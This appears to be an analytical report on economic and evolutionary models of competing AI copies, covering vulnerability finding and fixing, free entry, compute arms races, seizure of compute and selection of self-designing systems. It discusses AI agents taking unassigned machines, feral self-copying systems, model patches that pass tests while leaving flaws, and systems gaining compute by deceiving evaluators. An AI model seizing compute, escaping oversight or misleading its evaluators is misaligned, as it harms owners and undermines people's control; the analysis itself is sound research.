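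| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Findings grew by 45% in two months and fixes by 7%. Most of the 37,966 findings had never reached developers, which helps explain why only 217, fewer than one in a hundred, had been fixed. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company's staff had been able to review only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports another 4,866 flaws that maintainers, the people who look after a program, had been told about. On that basis, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew of.

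The true fraction is probably higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the record covers only open-source software, so it misses what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Maintainers may also fix many of the newer reports later. But even a repair rate ten times as high would be below one half.

Not every unrepaired flaw leads to an attack. VulnCheck counted 442 entries crediting Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, and knew of attackers using only two of those flaws.

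The gap between finding and fixing flaws arises partly because extra copies help more with finding. A thousand copies can search different parts of a program at once, and an attacker needs only one success. A repair has to block every way of exploiting the flaw without breaking anything else. Someone who knows the program usually has to approve the repair, and every user then has to install it. If a system has 100 flaws and its maintainers can handle only 20 repairs, the attacker has 16 usable flaws when each side finds 20, but 80 when each side finds all 100 (derived here). Once the maintainers reach their limit, adding copies to both sides helps only the attacker.

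False alarms also take up maintainers' time. Anthropic's newer scanning service leaves more of the checking to them, according to VulnCheck. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws.

Models can both find software flaws and repair them, but in mid-2026 they were less reliable at repair. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complicated flaws, with varying instructions and tools. Few of the repairs blocked every known attack without introducing errors. Some fixed only part of the flaw, some passed the tests without removing its cause, and some subtly changed how the program behaved. Six difficult cases are weak evidence about ordinary flaws, and newer models may do better.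 But a repair that passes its tests and leaves the flaw in place is worse than an obvious failure, because maintainers may believe the flaw is gone.

Defenders who control their own systems avoid some of these obstacles. In AISI's exercise, the institute's engineers could repair the weaknesses they found without waiting for an outside developer. A model used less than £150 in tokens to find a previously unknown weakness that took five separate steps to exploit, and the whole two-week project used less than £1,000. The engineers' time was still scarcer than tokens. Having a model read the source code was the easiest method to set up, but it took the most human time overall because experienced engineers had to separate the serious problems from a long list of harmless ones.

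## Letting the number of copies change

The number of sides has so far been an input to the model. If newcomers can join whenever a copy gains more resources than it uses, we have to solve for that number.

### Entry until nothing is left

Suppose that every copy pursues its own ends and holds one unit of compute. It would make b units of goods per period if it never fought, and it costs c units of goods to run. By the formula for n equal sides, each copy can expect an income of b/(1 + (n − 1)m). Newcomers stop arriving when this income has fallen to c, which happens at

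n = 1 + (b/c − 1)/m

The table sets c at 1 (derived here).

| Potential output (b) | Decisiveness (m) | Copies | Fighting share | Total output | Total running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 90% | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 95% | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 19 | 90% | 19 | 19 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 39 | 95% | 39 | 39 |

In the first row, nine of the ten units of compute fight and one works. When productivity doubles, the total rises to twenty units, of which nineteen fight and one still works. Output doubles too, but the ten extra copies use up the whole gain. The original ten benefit only until the extra copies arrive, earning 2 each instead of 1.

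With free entry, decisiveness (m) has no effect on the fighting share, whereas in the two-country model, as Skaperdas notes, a higher m always means more guns. A lower m makes each copy fight less, which leaves room for more copies, and they enter until the share returns to its previous level. The copies divide everything they make, so average income is b times the fraction of compute used for production. If entry brings that income down to c, the fighting share must be 1 − c/b.

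### What drives the result

A gap between b and c must therefore close, and in the table only extra fighting can close it, because four assumptions rule out the alternatives. The figures below are derived in this report, with m = 1, c = 1 and b = 10 unless stated otherwise.

In this model, every copy is a separate side. If the copies were instead split between two sides, one more worker would add 10 units to the pool, and its side could expect to get 5 of them. Both sides would keep renting compute until its price reached 5, and the fighting share would stay at one half. Hardware owners would collect as rent what the copies would otherwise have wasted.

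Compute is available in any quantity at the price c. If there were only enough hardware for five copies, each would earn 2, the hardware owners could charge 2 per copy, and the fighting share would be 80%. A hardware shortage therefore limits conflict among independent copies, but it also keeps useful copies from running.

The simplest case assumes that rivals can take all output and that extra work does not lower its price. If half of each copy's output is instead secure, its income cannot fall below 5 however many others join, so fighting alone cannot stop new copies from joining. They keep joining until lower prices for their work or more expensive compute make it unprofitable. If only the price of work adjusts, the value of each copy's output, b, falls to 2 and the fighting share ends just below 50%. If 90% of output is secure, b falls to about 1.1 and the fighting share to about 10%.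 In both cases wages fall to running cost, as Hanson argued, but with secure property most of the gain goes to customers.

When newcomers pay nothing to enter, ten copies use all 10 units they make just to keep running. If a government charged each independent copy 4 units per period, only two copies could cover both the fee and their compute. Those two would still make 10 units between them, with 2 going to compute and 8 to the government. The fee works only if the government can collect it everywhere that copies can be run.

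### The population race

Human groups can also grow in order to take more. In *Easter Island’s collapse*, de la Croix and Dottori (2008) model two clans that share an island without enforceable property rights. Events follow the same order in each generation:

1. Each clan decides how many children its adults will have, given the number it expects from the other clan.
2. The children grow up and become the clan's workers and potential fighters.
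3. The clans bargain over the crop. If they fail to agree, they fight, and the winner takes whatever the war has not destroyed.

Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of young adults, ω the fraction of the crop that a war would destroy, and γ the bargaining strength clan 1 has for other reasons, such as its leader's religious authority. Clan 1's share of the crop is then

γω + (1 − ω) × N₁ᵐ / (N₁ᵐ + N₂ᵐ)

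Parents gain from having more children because grown children support them in old age and a larger clan gets more of the crop. But children take effort to raise, and the next generation has to divide the crop among more people. Under a range of conditions, when one clan raises its birth rate, the other does best to raise its own too.

That alone doesn't produce a runaway race. In the simplest case, m is 1, war destroys nothing, children are no burden, and the crop does not depend on the number of workers. If the clans are equal in size and one raises its number of children per adult from 1 to 1.44, the other's best reply is only 1.2. The smaller clan has slightly more children than the larger one, so their sizes converge and the population settles.

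The outcome changes when numbers matter more in war. De la Croix and Dottori start with clans of 90 and 100 adults, raise m to 1.3 and let war destroy a tenth of the crop. The clans then choose about 1.47 and 1.36 children per adult. The smaller clan's share of the crop rises from 46.9% to 49.2%, and the number of adults on the island grows by 41% in one generation. If the crop stayed the same, each adult would have 29% less to eat. War is only a threat in this model and nobody fights, so the waste comes from the extra people each clan raised to strengthen its threat.

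In the simple case with equal clans, each adult has m(1 − ω)/(2 − m(1 − ω)) children, so the population grows whenever m(1 − ω) is above 1 (derived here). Population growth therefore rises with the decisiveness of war and falls with its destructiveness.

The population collapses if it outgrows what the island can renew. With the figures de la Croix and Dottori use, the natural resource can support about 667 adults indefinitely. Starting from 190 and growing by 41% a generation, the clans pass that number in four generations, or about 80 years (derived here). In fuller simulations, raising children takes resources and hunger reduces births, so small differences in the parameters can determine whether the population collapses. With m at 1.22 and ω at 0.4, the resource runs out after ten generations, but with m at 1.12 and ω at 0.5, births fall in time for it to recover. Collapse is also more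 likely when the resource regrows slowly or when productivity is higher, since higher productivity makes children easier to support.

The paper contrasts Easter Island with Tikopia, a smaller Pacific island whose population stayed near 1,200 for centuries. Tikopians limited their numbers through methods including celibacy, contraception, abortion and infanticide. De la Croix and Dottori suggest that war would have harmed Tikopians more than Easter Islanders, because frequent cyclones forced them to stockpile food and their fields needed constant work. Steep, jagged ground may also have favoured defenders, which would mean a lower m. But De la Croix and Dottori inferred these differences from geography after the outcomes were known, and nobody has measured m or ω on either island.

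The collapse itself is disputed. De la Croix and Dottori assume that Easter Island had more than 10,000 people at its peak and had lost most of them before Europeans arrived in 1722. According to Binghamton University's *Resilience, not collapse*, the anthropologists Robert DiNapoli and Carl Lipo compared radiocarbon dates with environmental records and found that the population grew steadily from settlement in the 12th or 13th century until 1722. They conclude that the island never had more than a few thousand people before then. If they are right, the collapse did not happen and Easter Island is not evidence that a population race has ruined a society, though the model would still show how one could.

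### When a birth takes seconds

Clans must choose their size about twenty years before they bargain, so neither can respond quickly if the other has grown, whereas owners of AI agents can wait until the talks begin to decide how many copies to run. Suppose two sides each have hardware for 100 copies and run 50. If side 1 starts its other 50, its share under the ratio form (with m = 1) rises from one half to two thirds, but only until side 2 does the same a few minutes later. Starting more copies therefore gives no lasting advantage against a rival with spare hardware.

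Chips, buildings and power supplies take far longer to add than copies, so the race moves from births to hardware, and bargaining depends on how many copies each side could run. If the two sides are competing for a fixed prize, worth 1,000 units however much hardware they add, then under the clans' sharing rule with γ at one half and m = 1, each would spend 250(1 − ω) units on hardware, or 200 if war would destroy a fifth of the prize (derived here). A treaty that limited running copies but not hardware would not affect this race.

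An owner with too many agents can also switch some off and keep their files, whereas an overpopulated island has to feed everyone already born. The surplus hardware remains, but it can be used for paid work if there is any. An arms race in compute would therefore waste less than a population race if the extra capacity had a good use in peacetime, and about as much if it stood idle.

Higher productivity used to benefit the existing population only until its numbers caught up. When a new crop made human workers more productive, that took a generation or more, and people ate better in the meantime. With spare hardware, the number of AI copies could catch up within hours, removing that period of benefit. If hardware is short, its owners get the benefit until someone builds more.

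### When anarchy lasts

Free entry determines how many sides a conflict can support, but those sides may not be able to coexist. Hirshleifer argues that a lasting balance requires low decisiveness and incomes above the survival minimum. He calls this balance anarchy because no higher authority maintains it, and regards it as a spontaneous but fragile order. If either condition fails, it may break down into a formless state he calls "amorphy", or give way to something more organised, such as a hierarchy.

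The value of m matters a lot when the sides fight over the same resource they fight with. Suppose two sides fight over compute, each uses the same fraction of what it has, and after each round they hold compute in proportion to their chances of winning. If side 1 has L times as much compute as side 2 before a round, it will have Lᵐ times as much afterward. The table starts with 600 units against 400, a lead of L = 1.5 (derived here).

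| | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead after one round | 1.22 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Lead after two rounds | 1.11 | 1.5 | 5.06 |
| Side 2's compute after two rounds | 475 | 400 | 165 |
| Side 2's compute after three rounds | 487 | 400 | 38 |

The sides drift back towards equality when m is below 1, but when m is above 1, any lead grows until one side has almost everything. If side 2 needed at least 100 units to survive, it would be eliminated after the third round, leaving a single power.

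The calculation assumes that both sides use the same share of their units to fight, but the paradox of power gives reason to doubt this. If side 2 used 60% of its 400 units and side 1 used 40% of its 600, both would fight with 240 and end the round with 500 each, whatever the value of m. Equal shares are more plausible when the winner can keep using captured compute for a long time, because the stakes are then high enough for both sides to put in everything they have.

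Under the difference form, the outcome also depends on the total amount of compute. With k at 0.004 and half of all compute used for fighting, a lead of 1.5 hardly changes if the two sides hold 1,000 units in total. If cheaper compute raises the total to 2,000, the lead grows to 2.2 after one round and 4.6 after two (derived here). A balance that has lasted for years could therefore fail because both sides grew at the same rate.

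Free entry also means that Hirshleifer's second condition is only just met, since newcomers keep arriving until incomes fall to the survival minimum. In the example with ten copies, a rise in running cost from 1 to 2 would force five of them to stop. Among people this would be a famine, but software may only be interrupted, if somebody keeps the files and restarts the copies when compute is cheap again.

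In Hirshleifer's model, contenders repeat a one-period game, each considering only the current round, until play settles into a steady state. Eggert, Itaya and Mino (2008), in *A Dynamic Model of Conflict and Cooperation*, instead model contenders who plan ahead. They divide their effort between building up a common stock and claiming shares of it, and the stock wears out gradually, as computing hardware does.

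This version has many equilibria. In one of them, each side's fighting effort rises in proportion to the stock. With two sides, m at 0.5, a stock that loses 10% of its value per period and future income discounted at 5%, the sides end up spending 60% of their effort on fighting (derived here). The standard model, in which goods last one period, gives 33% for the same m. The share is higher here because the sides fight repeatedly over a lasting stock. In other equilibria, the sides cooperate in part. Eggert and colleagues conclude that one of two similar economies can therefore end up rich with fairly stable property rights and the other poor with unstable ones, depending on what the contenders expect of each other. In most of these equilibria, a society that starts with a very large stock goes through a phase when everyone fights over it and nobody adds to it.

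### Seized compute that runs more attackers

Captured compute can run more copies of the attacker, and these can capture more compute. Whether this chain reaction grows depends on a threshold like the one for an epidemic. Let v be the amount of compute that each unit under the attacker's control captures per period, and h the number of periods before the owner gets a captured unit back. Seizure sustains itself only if

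v × h > 1

If each unit captures a tenth of a unit per period and owners take 5 periods to evict the intruder, each captured unit leads to only half a new capture, and the campaign dies out. If eviction takes 20 periods, each captured unit leads to two more (derived here). A campaign that would have died out can therefore grow exponentially just because owners have become slower to notice it, even if the attacker's skill hasn't improved.

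Growth also slows because v falls as easy targets run out. If the captured machines all have the same flaw, one widely installed patch may shut the attacker out of most of them at once. The attacker does better with several unrelated ways in, or with machines whose owners rarely install patches.

A copy running on stolen machines pays no rent, so its running cost is only what it spends on gaining and keeping access. Suppose such copies make 2 units each instead of 10, because few customers will deal with them, but keeping access costs only 0.1. With m = 1, the entry formula gives 20 copies, twice as many as in the lawful example, and a fighting share of 95% (derived here). Low earnings therefore do not prevent heavy fighting if the cost of holding stolen compute is low enough.

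Competition may also make theft more attractive as a way to grow. A lawful copy can save whatever it earns above its running cost and use it to rent more compute. Once new copies have entered and pushed earnings down to running cost, it can no longer grow this way.

AI agents have gained access to machines that nobody assigned to them, both in tests and in real incidents, which is evidence that v can be above zero. These cases provide little evidence about h, because a self-sustaining campaign also has to keep the machines, run capable copies on them and use those copies to take more. Records of how long intruders held each machine, and what they ran on it, would be more informative than a count of break-ins.

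### Machines that make machines

Copies can crowd out useful production without attacking anyone. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) describe an economy in which each firm has one machine and decides only how much electricity to give it. A machine with software of type h turns its first h units of output into new machines with the same software, and the rest into goods for people. Machines last one period, so an efficient machine makes exactly one replacement.

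Suppose the supply of electricity is fixed and M machines together make 400M/(100 + M) units of output. With 100 machines, output is 200 units. Replacing the machines uses 100 units and leaves 100 for people, which is the most they can get with any number of machines. With 300 machines, output is 300 units, and replacing the machines uses all of it (derived here).

Suppose that a copying error produces a few machines that make 1.1 copies of themselves instead of 1. If buyers can't tell these biased machines from the efficient ones, both kinds get as much electricity, and the biased machines increase by 10% a generation relative to the others. Starting at one for every thousand efficient machines, they would equal them in number after about 73 generations (derived here). Further errors could then produce machines with an even stronger bias, which could spread in the same way. Ely and Szentes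 prove that when software is completely opaque, the only stable outcome is for machines to make nothing but machines. People could cut off the electricity at any time, but no single firm has a reason to.

With perfect transparency, the market can stop the bias from spreading. If nobody will pay for copies of a biased machine, its owner cannot recover the cost of electricity and gives the machine less of it. But biased machines still take over if buyers can see the bias and pay the same price for every machine.

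Ely and Szentes show that some bias is always small enough to spread unless buyers can observe perfectly how many machines a seller's machine has made. Suppose the errors in their readings never exceed 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards that limit. Any reading above 1.1 then proves that a machine is biased, and the harshest possible market would destroy all its copies. A machine that makes 1.1 copies is detected half the time, so it leaves only 0.55 on average and its line dies out. One that makes 1.01 copies is detected just 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by about 0.5% a generation (derived here).

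The proof depends on the largest errors being vanishingly rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect the machine that averages 1.01 copies 5% of the time. That would reduce its average to 0.96 copies, so it would die out too (derived here). Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading. With records from a thousand machines known to run the same software, they could detect an average of 1.01 quite easily.

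Anyone with the original files can also compare a software copy with them and find every copying error, even if its effects are too small to notice. The model leaves out this check. But the check doesn't help when developers or AI systems deliberately write a new version, because the new files are supposed to be different.

The fighting share in this economy is zero, but people still end up with nothing. A low fighting share is therefore not enough to show that a society of copyable agents is good for anyone besides the agents.

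### Breeding for docility

Ely and Szentes's machines spread because nobody effectively selects against them. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that people usually would select against such machines. They are replying to Dan Hendrycks, who wrote in 2023 that competition among AI systems meets the conditions for natural selection (variation, inheritance and unequal reproduction) and will therefore favour selfish and power-seeking systems. Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions may hold, but point out that dog breeding meets them too, and breeders made many kinds of dog gentle and obedient by keeping aggressive animals from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction and what they want, and so far people decide which AI systems to copy, sell or discard.

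Market competition does not necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers value safety, regulators demand it and accidents are expensive for the airline. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are hard to understand. But breeders didn't understand genetics either, and they could still select for the traits they saw. Domestication doesn't guarantee safety, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI.

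The two papers differ mainly over what selectors can see and who is harmed by their mistakes. Owners notice when a dog bites, and they suffer if they keep it. But a machine that makes 1% too many copies may look normal, and its owner loses nothing if the copies sell for as much as the goods they replace. Human selection should therefore work well against obvious faults that harm the customer, and poorly against small biases whose harm is spread across everyone.

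*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers a case between these two, in which AI systems design their successors and people decide how much compute each system gets. Immediate success matters less than how well a system's descendants do. For example, a line whose members always leave two descendants outgrows one that alternates between three and one, because over two generations it multiplies by four rather than three. Without further assumptions, reproductive success need not rise over time. It does reach the highest attainable level if there is an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants like itself. That last assumption is more plausible for AI agents, which can easily be copied exactly, than for systems that redesign themselves each time.

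People can still select for the wrong thing. Harris shows that if evaluators reward usefulness plus whatever a system gains by misleading them, selection increases both. A system with 8 points of real usefulness that gains another 3 by deception gets more compute than an honest one with 10. The deception brings in compute whatever its motive, so Harris's result avoids Boudry and Friederich's objection that a system would need to be selfish already before it had a reason to deceive its breeders. Harris suggests allocating compute by objective performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. That would remove the reward for misleading an evaluator, though a system might still find ways to cheat on the task.

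People can choose which AI systems are copied only while they control the compute. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time. Customers and regulators would then no longer decide which systems multiply. Among systems that run on seized compute, those that capture machines fastest and hold them longest would spread, and docility would give them no advantage.
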